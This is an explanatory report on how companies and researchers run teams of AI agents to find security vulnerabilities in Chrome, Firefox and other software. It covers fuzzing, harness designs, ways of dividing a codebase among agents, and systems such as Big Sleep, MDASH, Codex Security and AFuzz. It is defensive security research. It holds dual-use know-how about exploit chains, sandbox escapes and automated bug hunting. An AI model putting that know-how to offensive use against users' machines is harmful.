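# Finding browser vulnerabilities with teams of AI agents

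## Why are browsers hard to secure, and how were their bugs found before agents?

A web browser downloads code from websites and runs it on the user's computer. Much of that code comes from people the user has no reason to trust, and a flaw in the browser can give them access to the whole machine. A bug that an attacker could use to do harm is a vulnerability, and a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities is an exploit. Browser makers have long looked for vulnerabilities by automated testing and by having experts read the source code. Since early 2026 they have also used teams of AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that repeatedly reads files, runs tools and acts on the results. Mozilla (which makes Firefox), Google (which makes Chrome), AI companies and university groups have run many agents in parallel over browser source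 code.

### A program in compartments

A browser contains a great deal of code to search. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Swiss university EPFL of the places where an attacker's data enters a browser, reports about 33 million lines in Chrome's graphics component, 12 million in the central process that coordinates everything else, 10 million in the engine that parses and lays out web pages, and 3 million in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the vast majority of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, is still in C++. Chromium and its sister projects also depend on more than 2,300 outside libraries, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. C++ programmers must keep track of how large each piece of memory is and whether it is still in use, and mistakes are inevitable in tens of millions of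 lines.

Browser makers assume as much, and try to limit what an attacker can gain from any one bug. They split the browser into separate processes and give each only the permissions it needs. The process that handles a web page (the renderer in Chrome, the content process in Firefox) runs in a sandbox, where the operating system keeps it away from the user's files and most of the rest of the machine. A privileged process (the browser process in Chrome, the parent process in Firefox) keeps the user's profile and cookies and receives mouse and keyboard input. Processes for graphics and networking mostly have permissions in between. When a page needs something the renderer may not do itself, such as showing a file dialog, the renderer sends a message to a more privileged process. This messaging is called inter-process communication, or IPC, and the receiver has to check every message as if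 an attacker had written it.

The partition has gaps. Zheng and colleagues point out that Firefox's graphics process runs without a sandbox on every system except Windows. Firefox also checks websites' security certificates in the parent process, which has the most privileges. Seven of the memory-corruption reports they collected concern this certificate code, and each of those bugs corrupts the parent process directly.

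One serious bug is rarely enough for an attack. Mozilla described the usual case in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model). A bug in the JavaScript engine gives the attacker control of one sandboxed process that handles one site. To get further, the attacker needs more exploits and a way around operating-system defences such as the randomising of memory addresses. A vulnerability that lets code leave the restricted process is called a sandbox escape. Chrome also confines V8, its JavaScript engine, to its own region of memory inside the renderer, so an attack that starts in V8 has to escape that region too. Code that already controls the renderer can bypass the privileged browser process by attacking the operating system's kernel through the few system calls still open to it.

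Attackers collect such bugs. In 2025 Google fixed a zero-day in V8, a vulnerability that attackers had begun to exploit before the software's makers knew about it. Google's threat analysts had reported it, which SecurityWeek took as a sign that a spyware vendor might be behind the exploit.

### Kinds of bug, and how serious they are

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not access. In an out-of-bounds write, the program writes past the edge of the space set aside for the data. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory after releasing it, when something else may be stored there. In a type confusion, it treats one kind of object as another. An attacker who can influence what ends up in the wrong place may be able to take control of the process. Memory corruption of this kind played a part in 67% of the exploit chains that defenders observed in real attacks on consumer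 devices, according to earlier work that Zheng and colleagues cite.

In a logic bug, the code runs as written without corrupting memory, but the programmers left out a check or got a rule wrong. In universal cross-site scripting, for instance, a browser flaw lets one site's script act inside another site's pages. A sandbox escape that Google found in Chrome in early 2026 also seems to be a logic bug. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, and it had been in the code for more than 13 years.

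Each browser maker rates its bugs for severity. Mozilla uses "sec-high" for a vulnerability that an attacker can trigger through normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page. "Sec-critical" bugs are technically the same, but Mozilla reserves that rating for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. A "sec-moderate" bug would be rated sec-high if it did not require unusual and complex steps from the victim, and a "sec-low" bug is an annoyance, such as a safe crash.

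These ratings do not count working attacks. Mozilla generally builds no exploit to find out whether a bug is usable. It rates a bug sec-high from predictable symptoms in a crash report and assumes that enough effort could make any such bug exploitable. Scales also differ between organisations. For one graphics bug of August 2025, Tenable's *CVE-2025-9478* (2025) shows a headline rating of "high" beside Chromium's own rating of "critical". (The label is a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One entry may cover a single bug or many.)

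### Fuzzing, sanitizers and human readers

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Some fuzzers make small changes to existing inputs, known as seeds. Others build each input from a grammar, which matters for languages like JavaScript, where a random change usually produces code that the engine rejects at once. Most also record which parts of the program each input reaches, then keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts. To aim a fuzzer at one part of a program, engineers write a fuzz target, a small function that passes the generated input to the code under test.

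Many memory errors do not crash the program when they happen, so engineers fuzz a test version that contains a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as they occur. The sanitizer that browser makers mention most is AddressSanitizer, which reports use-after-free and out-of-bounds errors. Mozilla relies on its reports when rating the severity of bugs.

Google has long used fuzzing on a large scale. Chromium Blog's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012) describes ClusterFuzz, a system that ran about six thousand copies of Chrome at once on several hundred virtual machines. A related service, OSS-Fuzz, has tested open-source projects for free since 2016, including many libraries that browsers contain. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities over eight years.

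Sanitizers do not detect logic bugs, because these bugs involve no illegal memory operations. Researchers can find some of them by running the same script in two engines, or in two modes of one engine, and comparing the results. Mozilla calls sandbox escapes "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing". Fuzzers can also miss bugs in code they reach, because a line that runs safely once may fail under other settings or in another state. In the cJSON library, for example, a new fuzz target exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had its own target.

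In 2026, agents found bugs in Firefox that earlier methods had missed. Mozilla lists a 15-year-old bug in the code for one HTML element and a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Fuzzers had missed a flaw in table layout for years. Another bug was in the compiler for WebAssembly, a compact format for fast web programs, in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had both fuzzed extensively.

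Chrome's security team still considers fuzzing especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. Mozilla's 15-year-old bug roughly fits that description, since it depended on edge cases in several far-apart parts of the browser. It is therefore hard to separate cleanly the bugs fuzzers can find from those they can't.

Human reviewers can examine any part of the code and reason about what it is supposed to do, but they have to know the subsystem well and get through only a fraction of it. Static analysis, in which a program inspects the source without running it, covers more code but produces more false positives, which are reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. Browser makers also pay outsiders for vulnerability reports. Google paid $15,000 and $10,000 for two use-after-free bugs fixed in the same 2025 update as the V8 zero-day.

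Researchers have had particular success with variant analysis, a manual method in which they start from a known vulnerability and look for new bugs with the same cause. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, observed that real attacks kept using exploits for variants of already patched bugs. The team concluded that fuzzing was not catching these variants and that attackers found it worth the effort to hunt for them by hand.

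### Where the bugs are and where the testing goes

Zheng and colleagues tried to measure how well browser testing matches the risk. They gathered 4,099 vulnerability reports for Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025. They sorted the 2,233 that described memory corruption by what the attacker has to supply and by the privileges of the process that the bug corrupts. Then they looked up how much of each component's code Chrome's fuzzers and OSS-Fuzz run.

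| What the attacker supplies | Memory-corruption reports | Share that hit the most privileged process or the kernel | Share of code lines that fuzzing reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (HTML, PDF) | 1,051 | 14% | 42% in the core page code, 17% in the web programming interfaces |
| Scripts (JavaScript, WebAssembly, graphics programs) | 371 | 0% | 65% in V8, 34% in the WebGL layer |
| Messages between processes, and system calls | 358 | 61% | 55% in the code that forwards messages, 15–36% in the code that acts on them |
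| Mouse, keyboard and touch input | 283 | 99% | 2–34% |
| Images, fonts, video, network data | 170 | 15% | 50–90% in most parsers, 1–12% in some code that talks to devices |

The mismatch is largest in the web programming interfaces, the functions a page's script uses for 3D graphics, video calls, sound or payments. They account for 485 reports, and 46% of those bugs corrupted a process more privileged than the renderer. Fuzzing reaches 0.1% of the lines in Chrome's module for WebGL, a 3D graphics interface, and 3.6% in the module for its successor, WebGPU. Academic fuzzers have not closed this gap. Zheng and colleagues counted twenty for JavaScript and WebAssembly and seven for documents, but only one for graphics programs, one for IPC and none for user input.

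Some of the causes are mundane. Chrome's source already contained grammars for generating WebGL and WebGPU calls, but the fuzz target that should have used them never loaded them. The driver shared by every fuzz target for Chrome's PDF engine left out optional functions that the real browser supplies, so a whole layer of the engine hardly ran. Many receivers of IPC messages had no dedicated fuzz target.

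The number of bug reports for a part of the browser depends on how much people have tested it as well as on how many bugs it has. For example, of the survey's 59 reports about shaders (small programs that run on the graphics processor), 33 date from 2024, and most of those came from one academic project that had built new fuzz targets for that code. The coverage figures are for Chrome alone, while the reports also include Firefox. Safari is missing because Apple does not publish descriptions of its bugs. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to decide which reports involved memory corruption and what kind of input triggered the bugs, though one of them checked a random hundred by hand and agreed with every label. These limitations do little to weaken the main finding, since 0.1% coverage is low by any standard.

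The survey also shows reported bugs shifting towards the more privileged parts of the browser. Reports about images, fonts and other binary data fell from 68 in 2016 to single digits after 2018, as the Flash plug-in disappeared and OSS-Fuzz improved. Reports about IPC rose from 3 in 2016 to a peak of 93 in 2023. A single defence can also change the number of reports. Chrome's reports about user input fell from 112 in 2022 to 7 in 2025, after Google introduced MiraclePtr, which keeps memory from being reused while any protected reference to it remains. The underlying mistakes are still in the code, but attackers can no longer exploit them.

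### Language models, from 2023 to the start of 2026

Google first used language models to help its fuzzers. Google (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of a project's code on average. To reach more, people, often volunteers, had to write more fuzz targets, so Google had a model write them instead. One tool picked out a promising, under-fuzzed part of the code, the model wrote a target for it, and other software compiled the target, ran it and measured the change in coverage. If the target failed to compile, the model received the errors and tried again. Coverage in the test projects rose by between 1.5% and 31%. In one small library, tinyxml2, it rose from 38% to 69% of lines, which Google estimated would have taken a person at least a day.

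By November 2024 the models also ran their own fuzz targets, corrected obvious mistakes and sorted the resulting crashes. Google had extended coverage in 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in software that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. Google thought no existing human-written target could have found it.

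A different line of work gave the model the researcher's job. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero described Naptime, an early example of a harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, a task, limits and a way to report. The model could look up any function in the source code and see where else the program used it. It could also run Python scripts to build precise inputs, then run the target program in a debugger to see what those inputs did. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. The target program was built with AddressSanitizer, so memory errors showed up reliably.

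Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs with planted bugs that Meta published that year. Meta's researchers had shown each model a whole source file and asked for a single answer with no room for reasoning. They concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on their buffer-overflow tasks. Glazunov and Brand raised this to 0.20 by asking the same question twenty times and taking the best answers. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 in a single run of at most 16 steps and 1.00 over ten runs, so most of the improvement came from the harness.

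The gain was smaller on the harder memory-corruption tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 over twenty runs in Naptime, compared with 0.42 over twenty attempts with AddressSanitizer but without Naptime. Many of these tasks had an unintended easy solution, and the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.32 after Glazunov and Brand removed it. Smaller models had trouble chaining the tools together.

They had also hoped that a model would pursue several distinct hypotheses within one run, but it did this very inefficiently. They recommended many independent runs instead, with automatic checks to pick out the successes. They concluded that the models could do "admittedly rather basic" vulnerability research, on puzzles where there is always a bug and the way to reach it is obvious. In a real program, much of the work is finding the right place to look.

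Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, and its developers narrowed the search by using it for variant analysis. They collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change, asking it to look for related problems that hadn't been fixed. In early October 2024 they reported an exploitable memory bug to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

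The run was messier than that makes it sound. The agent started with a vague suspicion about one function. Its first test case failed because the SQLite build lacked a component, so it tried again with a substitute. The crash it eventually produced came from a slightly different bug, only loosely connected to the change it had started from, and it explained the cause properly only after seeing the crash. The team remarked that human researchers often work like this too.

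Fuzzing had missed the bug mostly for the sort of reason that Zheng and colleagues found in Chrome. OSS-Fuzz tested a build of SQLite without the relevant extension, and another fuzz target contained an older version of the function that predated the bug. The team then fuzzed the right build for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find the bug, although they acknowledged that their fuzzer was poorly suited to a text format like SQL. They called their own results "highly experimental" and thought that a target-specific fuzzer would probably do at least as well.

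Mozilla's early attempts to review Firefox's code with language models produced too many false positives to be worth extending.

In 2025 Big Sleep moved on to browsers. Google's release notes, reprinted by FreeBSD, credit it with a high-severity out-of-bounds write reported in July. The bug was in ANGLE, the layer of Chrome that implements WebGL. In August Big Sleep found the ANGLE bug that Chromium rated critical, a use-after-free (Hackread, *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability*). The update that fixed the V8 zero-day also fixed another ANGLE bug that Big Sleep had found, according to SecurityWeek. In V8, Big Sleep found an out-of-bounds write (Paganini, *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI*) and two other bugs, both high-severity, which were reported in August and October and are listed in later release notes, also reprinted by FreeBSD. In November Apple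 fixed five flaws that Big Sleep had found in WebKit, Safari's engine (Paganini, 2025, *Google Big Sleep found five vulnerabilities in Safari*).

Zheng and colleagues found many bugs and little fuzzing in ANGLE, among other places, so an agent might be expected to do well there. The V8 bugs are stronger evidence that agents could find bugs that fuzzing misses, because V8 is among the most heavily fuzzed parts of any browser. But these bugs were found one at a time over several months, and the release notes do not include the number of runs or the number of wrong reports.

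In January 2026, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported better fuzzing of the V8 sandbox, a new PNG decoder in the memory-safe language Rust, and compiler checks against out-of-bounds errors that protected more than 78% of Chromium's own C++ code, up from 65% a year earlier. It mentioned AI only as a browser feature that needed protection. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) said that the number of security bugs was rising "because AI models are increasingly good at finding security vulnerabilities".

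## How do teams divide a browser among many agents?

No agent can read a whole browser in one run, so a team has to split up the work to search all of it. The team must decide where each agent looks and what it knows about the rest of the browser, and must keep agents from reporting the same bug. Bad choices are expensive. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can generate diverse test inputs and work out the dependencies in complicated programming interfaces, but that each test typically costs more than it does in traditional fuzzing. A team therefore can't let agents waste millions of tests on unpromising code, as it could with a fuzzer.

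Five companies have described their methods. Anthropic and Mozilla assign agents to files. Google and Microsoft put more work into what the agents know before they start, although Microsoft's published runs were on Windows, not a browser. OpenAI's system mostly follows changes to the code.

### One file per agent

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's simple harness in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They start a container, a sealed-off software environment that holds the target program and its source code. Inside it they run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Mythos Preview as the model and a paragraph of general instructions. The agent reads the code and guesses what might be wrong. It tests the guess by running the program, with a debugger if needed, and tries something else if the guess fails. It then reports either that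 it found no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it.

Many copies of the same agent with the same instructions would keep finding the same bugs. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask each agent to focus on a different file, which also lets them run many agents at once. A model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles user logins might get a 5. The team starts with the highest-rated files and works down the list, without processing every file.

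These examples describe what a file does but not how much testing it has already had, which could matter in a browser. An image parser seems to deserve a 5 because it handles raw data from the internet, but fuzzing already covers most image parsers in Chrome fairly well. A model might take past testing into account when it rates a file. Anthropic has not published the ratings for Firefox, so outsiders can't check how well the ratings predicted where the bugs were.

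Even with good ratings, most of the money goes to runs that don't find the best bug. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious being a 27-year-old bug. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the team points out that nobody could have picked that run in advance. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000.

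Teams can also divide the work by entry point, a place where a tester can feed data into the code, instead of by file. For an internal benchmark on about a thousand open-source projects, Anthropic made one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points.

Anthropic first searched Firefox before Mythos Preview, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The search grew out of a test of whether Anthropic's models could find a set of old Firefox CVEs again in earlier versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 found a high percentage of them, but it might have read about some in its training data, so the researchers then had it search the current version for unknown bugs, which it could not have memorised.

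The researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, partly because it is fairly independent and an agent can analyse it on its own. The engine also runs untrusted code from every website the user visits. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. While the researchers were confirming and submitting that bug, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. The team then moved on to other parts of the browser, eventually scanning nearly 6,000 C++ files and sending Mozilla 112 reports.

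Anthropic does not explain how it assigned those files. Carlini and colleagues write that they used the same harness for Mythos Preview as in their earlier bug hunts, so they probably assigned the files in a similar way.

After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems and used Opus 4.6 to look first for sandbox escapes, which come late in an attack. This was a sensible place to start because fuzzers seldom find such bugs.

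An attacker attempting a sandbox escape already controls the sandboxed process. To simulate this, Mozilla lets the agent change Firefox's source code, provided that the changed code runs only inside that process. The agent can then look for an escape without first finding a bug that gives an attacker control of the process, so Mozilla can search for the two kinds of bug separately. Mozilla's bug bounty programme has similar rules for human researchers.

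At first, Mozilla's engineers watched the agents work in a terminal and adjusted the instructions and the harness's logic as they went. Once this was working well, they spread the job over many virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can be created and deleted at will, and gave each machine one target file. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that each machine holds its own copy of the Firefox code. He adds that when the analysis is over, the harness writes any findings to an internal database and the machine is destroyed.

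Mozilla chooses the files, and sometimes individual functions, by "a mix of human judgement and automated signals". It doesn't name the signals, which could be anything from fuzzing coverage to the number of past bugs in a file. The choice of signals would greatly affect what the agents find.

Mozilla distinguishes the harness, which another project might be able to reuse, from the pipeline around it. The pipeline covers what to look for, where to look and what to do with the results. Mozilla thinks every project has to build its own, because each has its own code, tools and habits. Mozilla adjusted its pipeline many times with the Firefox engineers who were receiving the bugs. Once the pipeline was running, switching to a new model was trivial, so Mozilla could use Mythos Preview as soon as it got access.

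Giving each agent its own file keeps two agents from reading the same file, but it doesn't stop them from trying the same attack. In the logs, Mozilla's staff found many attempts to escape the sandbox by tampering with the template objects that JavaScript code in the parent process relies on. Outside researchers had used this route in earlier years, and Mozilla had since closed it by changing Firefox's design, so every attempt failed. Mozilla was delighted that its earlier work had paid off, but the agents had spent effort on an approach that could not succeed. Mozilla doesn't mention any way for one agent to warn the others about an approach that has failed.

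### What the agents know about the rest of the code

An agent that starts from one file may need to know a lot about other files. For example, whether a missing check is a bug can depend on where the data comes from. Mozilla published one report about an image that a compromised web-page process could pass to the parent process for decoding. This was a problem even if the decoding code was correct, because the parent process should not have trusted the source of the image. Mozilla describes this sort of reasoning as difficult to automate.

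Google addresses this by giving its agents written background. In early 2026 the Chrome security team built a harness that used Gemini, Google's model family, to search the broader Chrome codebase. The team then encouraged Chrome's developers to add SECURITY.md files to the source code. These files help a model understand the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of the browser to a more trusted one. A second agent, the "critic", also reads the files when it reviews findings.

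Google also built the agents a knowledge base containing every CVE previously identified in Chrome and the project's entire Git history, the record of all changes to the code. A model's training data ends at some date and may include only part of this material. An agent examining a function can in principle use the knowledge base to find out why someone wrote it that way and whether similar code has failed before.

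The harness works with several models, some proprietary and some open-weights (which anyone can download and run). Google says this lets it use the strengths of each, but doesn't say which models it uses or what each is good at.

Google runs its agents over the same code more than once because a model can miss a bug on one run and notice it on the next, and because newer models find bugs that older ones missed. Anthropic assigns files to its agents to avoid repeated finds, while Google accepts some repetition so that it misses fewer bugs. A team can do both by giving every agent a different file and then going through the whole list again. Google has not published how many new bugs a second or third pass finds with the same model. If that number were large, a single pass over a browser would be poor evidence of how many bugs remain.

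Google's searching agents are also restricted to analysing the source code "strictly at rest", so they don't run the browser to test an idea. Their reports are therefore based only on reading the code, and a separate process later tries to reproduce the bug. Anthropic's and Mozilla's agents don't have this restriction, and they have usually made the program fail before they report anything.

Microsoft prepares its agents more elaborately. Its *Defense at AI speed* presents MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that Microsoft engineers used to search Windows networking and authentication code in spring 2026. Before any agent looks for bugs, a preparation stage indexes the source code, then analyses past changes to map the attack surface (all the places where an attacker can supply data) and build a threat model (an account of who might attack the program and how).

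Auditor agents next examine selected paths through the code and record possible bugs, each with a hypothesis and evidence. Microsoft built its specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. They work independently, and the system combines their results into a single report. Other agents then argue about each finding and try to prove it. Every stage has its own instructions, tools and rules for when to stop.

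MDASH also uses different models for different work. The most capable ones do the heavy reasoning. Smaller, cheaper models handle debates that the system repeats many times. A second top model, from a different family or version, provides an independent assessment. Experts can add plugins with knowledge that a general model lacks, such as the rules of a particular file format.

Microsoft argues that this structure is necessary because serious bugs often can't be seen by looking at one place in the code. One of its examples is a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. The faulty behaviour was spread across six source files, and the best evidence for it was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code. Microsoft says no analysis of a single file could have found it.

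This is a good argument against showing a model one file and asking for an answer. It is weaker against Anthropic's and Mozilla's designs, where the agent starts from an assigned file but can look at anything else in the source. Mozilla's agents found bugs that depended on distant parts of Firefox, such as the 15-year-old HTML bug. Microsoft says that systems with a single model missed the double free, but it doesn't describe a test of such a system on the same code. The example shows that agents need to compare distant files, but not that a hundred specialists do this better than one generalist.

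Microsoft's MDASH succeeded on 88.45% of the tasks in CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. For each task, the system receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the bug, and has to produce an input that triggers it. When Microsoft examined the failures, it found that 82% of the findings in the wrong part of the code came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no file or function. Microsoft doesn't report what share of all the tasks had such descriptions, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the pattern suggests that even a large system with a preparation stage has trouble selecting targets when it isn't told where to look, as it can't be in a search for unknown bugs.

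Much of MDASH would make sense for a browser. Microsoft's list of plugin subjects includes the trust boundaries between processes and the internal states of video and audio decoders, which are as relevant to Chrome and Firefox as to Windows. Both browsers also have long public histories that a preparation stage could use to build a threat model. Other plugins, such as those for Windows kernel conventions, would help little. Windows source code is private, and Microsoft stresses that general models have not been trained on it. Those models have probably been trained on a good deal of Firefox and Chromium code, so they may need less background on it.

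### Searching each change as it arrives

Browser code changes every day, so a search of the whole codebase is out of date as soon as it finishes. Teams can instead treat each change as a separate job.

OpenAI designed its system around this idea. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first analyses a whole repository (a project's code and its history) and writes a threat model, which sets out the project's design and what it needs to protect. The agent then checks each new change against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a project first connects, the agent also searches its past changes for existing bugs. In March 2026 OpenAI made Aardvark part of Codex, its programming agent, and renamed it Codex Security.

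Much like a human researcher, the agent reads code, writes and runs tests, and uses other tools. It doesn't depend on fuzzing. When it suspects a vulnerability, it explains its reasoning step by step in notes on the code, then tries to trigger the bug in an isolated environment.

OpenAI found in its tests that around 1.2% of changes introduce bugs, so most of the agent's jobs will turn up nothing, but each job is small and has an obvious place to start. Duplicated work is also less of a problem, because each change arrives only once. If the agent finds a bug straight away, the developers can fix it before it reaches any user.

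A change can also be dangerous when nothing in the altered lines looks wrong, so an agent that read only those lines would miss the danger. Google gives the example of code that is safe until somebody alters a small piece of logic in an unrelated part of the browser. For this reason, OpenAI's agent compares every change with the whole repository, and Google wants its models to examine how a change affects other code, as well as checking it against known patterns of mistakes.

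The Chrome team now searches in both ways. It considers bulk scans of the codebase too slow to keep up with Chrome's development, so the system that tests Chrome's code now also runs Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google AI security tool, on all changes every 24 hours. In May 2026 these tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. Mozilla also plans to scan patches and expects this to work at least as well as scanning files, but it had not started when it published that forecast.

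Scanning new changes won't find bugs that are already in the code. Searches of existing code found Chrome's 13-year-old sandbox escape and Firefox's 20-year-old XSLT bug. OpenAI's scan of past changes partly addresses this, but a browser's history is enormous, and two changes made ten years apart can each look harmless but together create a bug.

OpenAI has also searched browsers itself. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) says OpenAI researchers reported five exploitable vulnerabilities in V8. Three were found and fixed within days of entering the code, as one would expect from a search of recent changes. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex Security found them or how the researchers divided V8 among agents, and it gives just as little detail about roughly a week of work on WebKit. GPT-5.5 also found a Firefox bug while OpenAI was testing the model for safety. In November 2026, Free Press Journal's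 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* reported that a newer OpenAI model had identified 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What sets the target | What the agents get to know | How the team limits duplicates | What the published description leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (Anthropic) | A model's rating of each file from 1 to 5 | The source code and a running copy of the program | A different file for each agent | The ratings for Firefox, and the number of agents running at once |
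| Mozilla | Human judgement and automated signals | The source code and a build of Firefox that the agent can test and partly change | One file per virtual machine, then a comparison with known bugs | The signals, the number of machines and the share of Firefox searched |
| Google (Chrome) | The broader codebase, plus every new change | Past CVEs, the full code history and developers' notes on what to trust | A check for duplicates when reports come in; repeated passes are deliberate | How agents share out the code, which models they use and how many passes they make |
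| Microsoft (MDASH, on Windows) | An attack surface and threat model drawn from the code and its history | Indexes of the code, specialist instructions and experts' plugins | A later stage that merges equivalent findings | The specialities of most agents, and the cost of a run |
| OpenAI (Codex Security) | Each new change, and past changes when a project first connects | The whole repository and a threat model of it | One job per change | The number of agents, and how they share out a long history |

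Anthropic and Mozilla try to prevent duplicate findings before the search, while Microsoft merges them afterwards, for example by grouping findings that the same patch would fix. Prevention saves money, but a team that never lets agents overlap misses the cases where two agents independently suspect the same bug, which is some evidence that the bug is real.

The missing numbers make it hard to interpret a lack of findings. Anthropic comes closest to reporting how much of a browser its agents searched, with a count of 6,000 files, but it doesn't say how many C++ files Firefox has in total. If agents reported nothing in a component, it may be sound, or they may never have looked at it. This matters especially for the web programming interfaces, which fuzzers hardly reach. Zheng and colleagues consider language models promising for such code. None of the five descriptions contains a breakdown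 of effort by component, so it's unclear whether the agents are searching code that fuzzers miss or code that fuzzers already cover.

### Splitting the search into separate roles

In most of these designs, the agent that receives a target does everything from the first reading to the report. Some teams working on other software have split this job into separate steps for mapping the code, preparing inputs and exploring.

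In an experiment, Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, had a model prepare a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a widely used compression library (*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, 2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, wrote fuzz targets for a dozen entry points, made several builds of the library (some with sanitizers) and produced seeds. Engineers set the goals and refined the instructions. According to OpenAI, the system used coverage measurements to decide what to explore next and dropped weak candidates. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled person would have needed weeks to do this work.

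The fuzzer then does most of the testing at little expense, and the model writes the fuzz target, which used to require an expert. This could help Chrome, which has many IPC receivers without a dedicated fuzz target. But zlib is a small library with a narrow job. A fuzz target for a browser component often has to imitate several other parts of the browser before the code will run, and the zlib experiment doesn't show that a model can write one in a day.

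In another project, Trail of Bits divided the work by past bug. Its pipeline extracts the pattern behind each old CVE and gives each pattern to a separate agent, which looks for related flaws in the target code. Other agents remove false positives and duplicates before a person sees the results. The pipeline is designed to run this kind of search, called variant analysis, over many projects.

The academic system *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) divides the work by "suspicious points" in the code. Language-model agents analyse the code around these points, and a fuzzer that measures coverage helps to test them. Its developers argue that the points give the search a natural end, which a search by language models alone lacks. The system detected 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark. It also found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects, and maintainers have so far confirmed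 26 of these vulnerabilities. All 19 projects belonged to OSS-Fuzz, so they already had fuzz targets, which many browser components lack.

The largest run with separate roles was on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a pipeline that uses "scout" and "analyst" agents for discovery. Later stages validate the findings, assess exploitability and write patches. A single run validated 948 vulnerabilities that would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per vulnerability. In earlier work on the kernel, OpenAI had GPT-5.5-Cyber first pick out the security-relevant components from more than 30 million lines of code, then look for bugs in them.

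That is about as much code as Zheng and colleagues counted in the largest part of Chrome, so size alone shouldn't prevent a team from mapping a browser in the same way. The threat model would be harder to write. All 948 Linux bugs involve the same kind of attacker, someone who can already run programs on the machine and wants more control over it. In a browser, the attacker may be a web page, a process compromised through an earlier bug, or a remote server, and the same line of code can be safe against one of them but vulnerable to another.

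## Do past bugs and specialised agents raise the yield?

Google, Microsoft and Trail of Bits all use past bugs to guide their agents, and several teams split the work among agents with different roles. Both practices cost money, and companies seldom publish what a simpler search would have found. The most detailed comparison is in *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026), from KAIST, a South Korean university. The paper describes AFuzz, a system that starts its agents from old bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Park and Yun removed or replaced several of AFuzz's parts and counted the bugs each version found.

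### How AFuzz searches from an old bug

AFuzz automates variant analysis. Each search starts with a seed report from Chromium's public bug tracker and passes through four agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. The Analyzer reads the report, the patch, the developers' discussion and the surrounding code, then explains in writing what went wrong and how. The Investigator looks for other places in V8 where the programmers may have made the same mistaken assumption, and writes a "scenario" for each, giving a location and a hypothesis. The Scenario Analyzer writes and runs test code to check the hypothesis, looking for a crash, a failed internal check or a result that breaks the rules of JavaScript. Finally, the Validator reruns the test, judges the evidence and writes a report, which a person checks before anything goes to the browser maker.

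One of AFuzz's finds shows why the method can reach bugs that a fuzzer would miss. Big Sleep had reported an integer truncation (a number cut off because it is too large for the space set aside for it) in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Starting from that report, AFuzz found another truncation in Turboshaft, a different part of V8's compiler system. The code that stores the number looks different in the two places, and the two test cases have almost nothing in common. A fuzzer that made small changes to the old test case would have stayed near the old bug, and a tool that matches code patterns would have missed the new one because the code was too different. The agent could connect the two bugs because it worked from a description of the mistake.

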